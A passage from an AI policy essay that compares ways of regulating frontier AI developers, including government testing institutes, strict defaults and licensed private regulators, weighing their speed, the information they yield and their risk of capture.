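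A strict default gives companies a reason to disclose only the facts that help them. A developer whose internal tests went badly will wait 90 days and say nothing, although the regulator can still draw its own conclusions from the silence. The regulator also has to be able to judge the proof companies submit. If it can't, it will either reject good tests or accept whatever a well-known company sends, and companies will then lobby over the exceptions.

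### Experts on the government's payroll

The Commerce Department's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test frontier models themselves. Unlike the official in the model of biased advice, they don't have to guess how much a company is exaggerating about anything they can observe directly. Testing can show whether a model writes working cyberattacks, but not how many engineers a company would need to comply with a new rule.

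Testers also need developers to give them access to their models, which has been largely voluntary in the United States. Anthropic promised CAISI's testers broader early access only after the government had taken Fable 5 offline. A company that dislikes a result could be slower to share its next model, so even independent testers have some reason to stay on good terms with developers.

CAISI has very little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million,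 but withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

According to Bullock (2026), Britain's institute receives ten times as much funding as CAISI, which would put the British budget at around $100 million a year. Most of the leading developers it studies are American. Bullock credits the institute with early successes and treats it as proof that a government can attract talented people even though it probably can't match AI companies' pay.

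Bullock's argument for spending more in the United States resembles the case for early engagement, except that officials should move first. Bullock argues that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. The country may then need complicated rules, which only the federal government has the resources to run. The government can't build that ability in days or even months, so Congress should start now, before anyone knows what the rules ought to be.

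In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate later by hiring experts, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report what they find. They warn that if governments wait until the risks are obvious, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed." A Lawfare article similarly argues for bringing more technical talent into government after the confused response to Mythos.

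Libertarians object that an agency with the power to regulate may go looking for things to regulate, and Bullock accepts that this has some force. Bullock can't promise that it won't happen, but thinks companies would still prefer a competent agency if the public suddenly demanded action. The shutdown of Fable 5 partly supports this, since the talks went better once specialists were involved. But CAISI already existed on June 12 and that didn't prevent the order, so expertise helps only if the officials who make the decision consult it.

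Hiring also carries some risk of capture. The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that make them, and may want to go back. A government can limit how soon they return, but if the limits are too strict, fewer will take government jobs.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that governments can keep up with AI by writing technical rules themselves. They also think it undemocratic to leave the details to industry, because many of those details are really choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for faster innovation. They would divide the work:

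1. The government decides what outcome it wants. For a bank that uses AI, this might be a limit on how many fraudulent transactions the system approves.
2. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete with each other, and the government audits their results.

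Private regulators would gather the technical knowledge. A private regulator of banks, for instance, could require them to let its software continuously sample their transactions. Hadfield and Clark hope competition would push private regulators to invent cheaper and better methods of this kind, because they don't expect governments to do so.

Clark helped found Anthropic, which would be one of the customers. But the two first published the idea in December 2019, before Anthropic existed, and their proposal would give the company less control over the rules than it has had over some recent state laws.

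The main problem is that private regulators are paid by the companies they regulate. A company may choose the regulator that causes it the least trouble, as Bullock expects to happen with auditors in Illinois. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and the agencies gave high ratings to risky ones. The danger seems worse for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If a private regulator has five clients and fails one of them, it could lose a fifth of its business.

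There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

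But that remedy conflicts with the theory behind regulatory markets. If companies can't choose their regulators, the regulators no longer compete for them, and that competition was supposed to produce better methods. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licenses of regulators that perform poorly. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to AI auditors.

This works only if the government can tell which regulators are failing. For fraud, it can count fraudulent transactions, but catastrophes are too rare for a count to be informative. Suppose a careful regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its clients at 1 in 1,000 each year, and a careless one lets it rise to 1 in 50. The careless regulator would still have about a 90% chance of going five years without a catastrophe. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires the kind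 of technical staff the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

### Comparing the five

The ratings below are rough judgments, and any of these methods could do better or worse with different people running it.

| Method | Who writes the rule | Speed | Information gained | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rulemaking | A committee drafts, the agency decides | Slow, nearly 3 years at the EPA | Good on practical details, poor on anyone without a seat | High if companies can outspend the other members |
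| European-style code | Independent chairs, with official approval | About 8 months from first draft to final text | Broad, with some private detail from developers | Moderate, mostly in closed meetings |
| Strict default | Officials, with exceptions that companies propose | Quick to impose, slower to refine | Good on cheaper alternatives, poor on bad news | Moderate, mostly in the exceptions |
| Government experts | Officials | Years to build, then days to use | Good on what models can do, poor on costs | Fairly low, but depends on access and recruitment |
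| Regulatory markets | Government sets goals, private regulators choose methods | Slow to set up, then quick to adjust | Potentially the most detailed | High if developers choose and pay |

A government can combine these approaches. Technical staff would make the others work better, because an agency needs them to judge a company's proof under a strict default, audit private regulators, or notice when a negotiating committee has agreed to something senseless. They are also cheap. Even the $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted for CAISI is less than Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, started with.

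Even a well-funded CAISI wouldn't have known that libraries own old books with lead in the ink. Officials learn about problems like that by asking many different people, including those who don't know a rule will affect them. Publishing a draft and allowing a few months for comments would often be enough, and adding that step to any of the five would take almost no effort.
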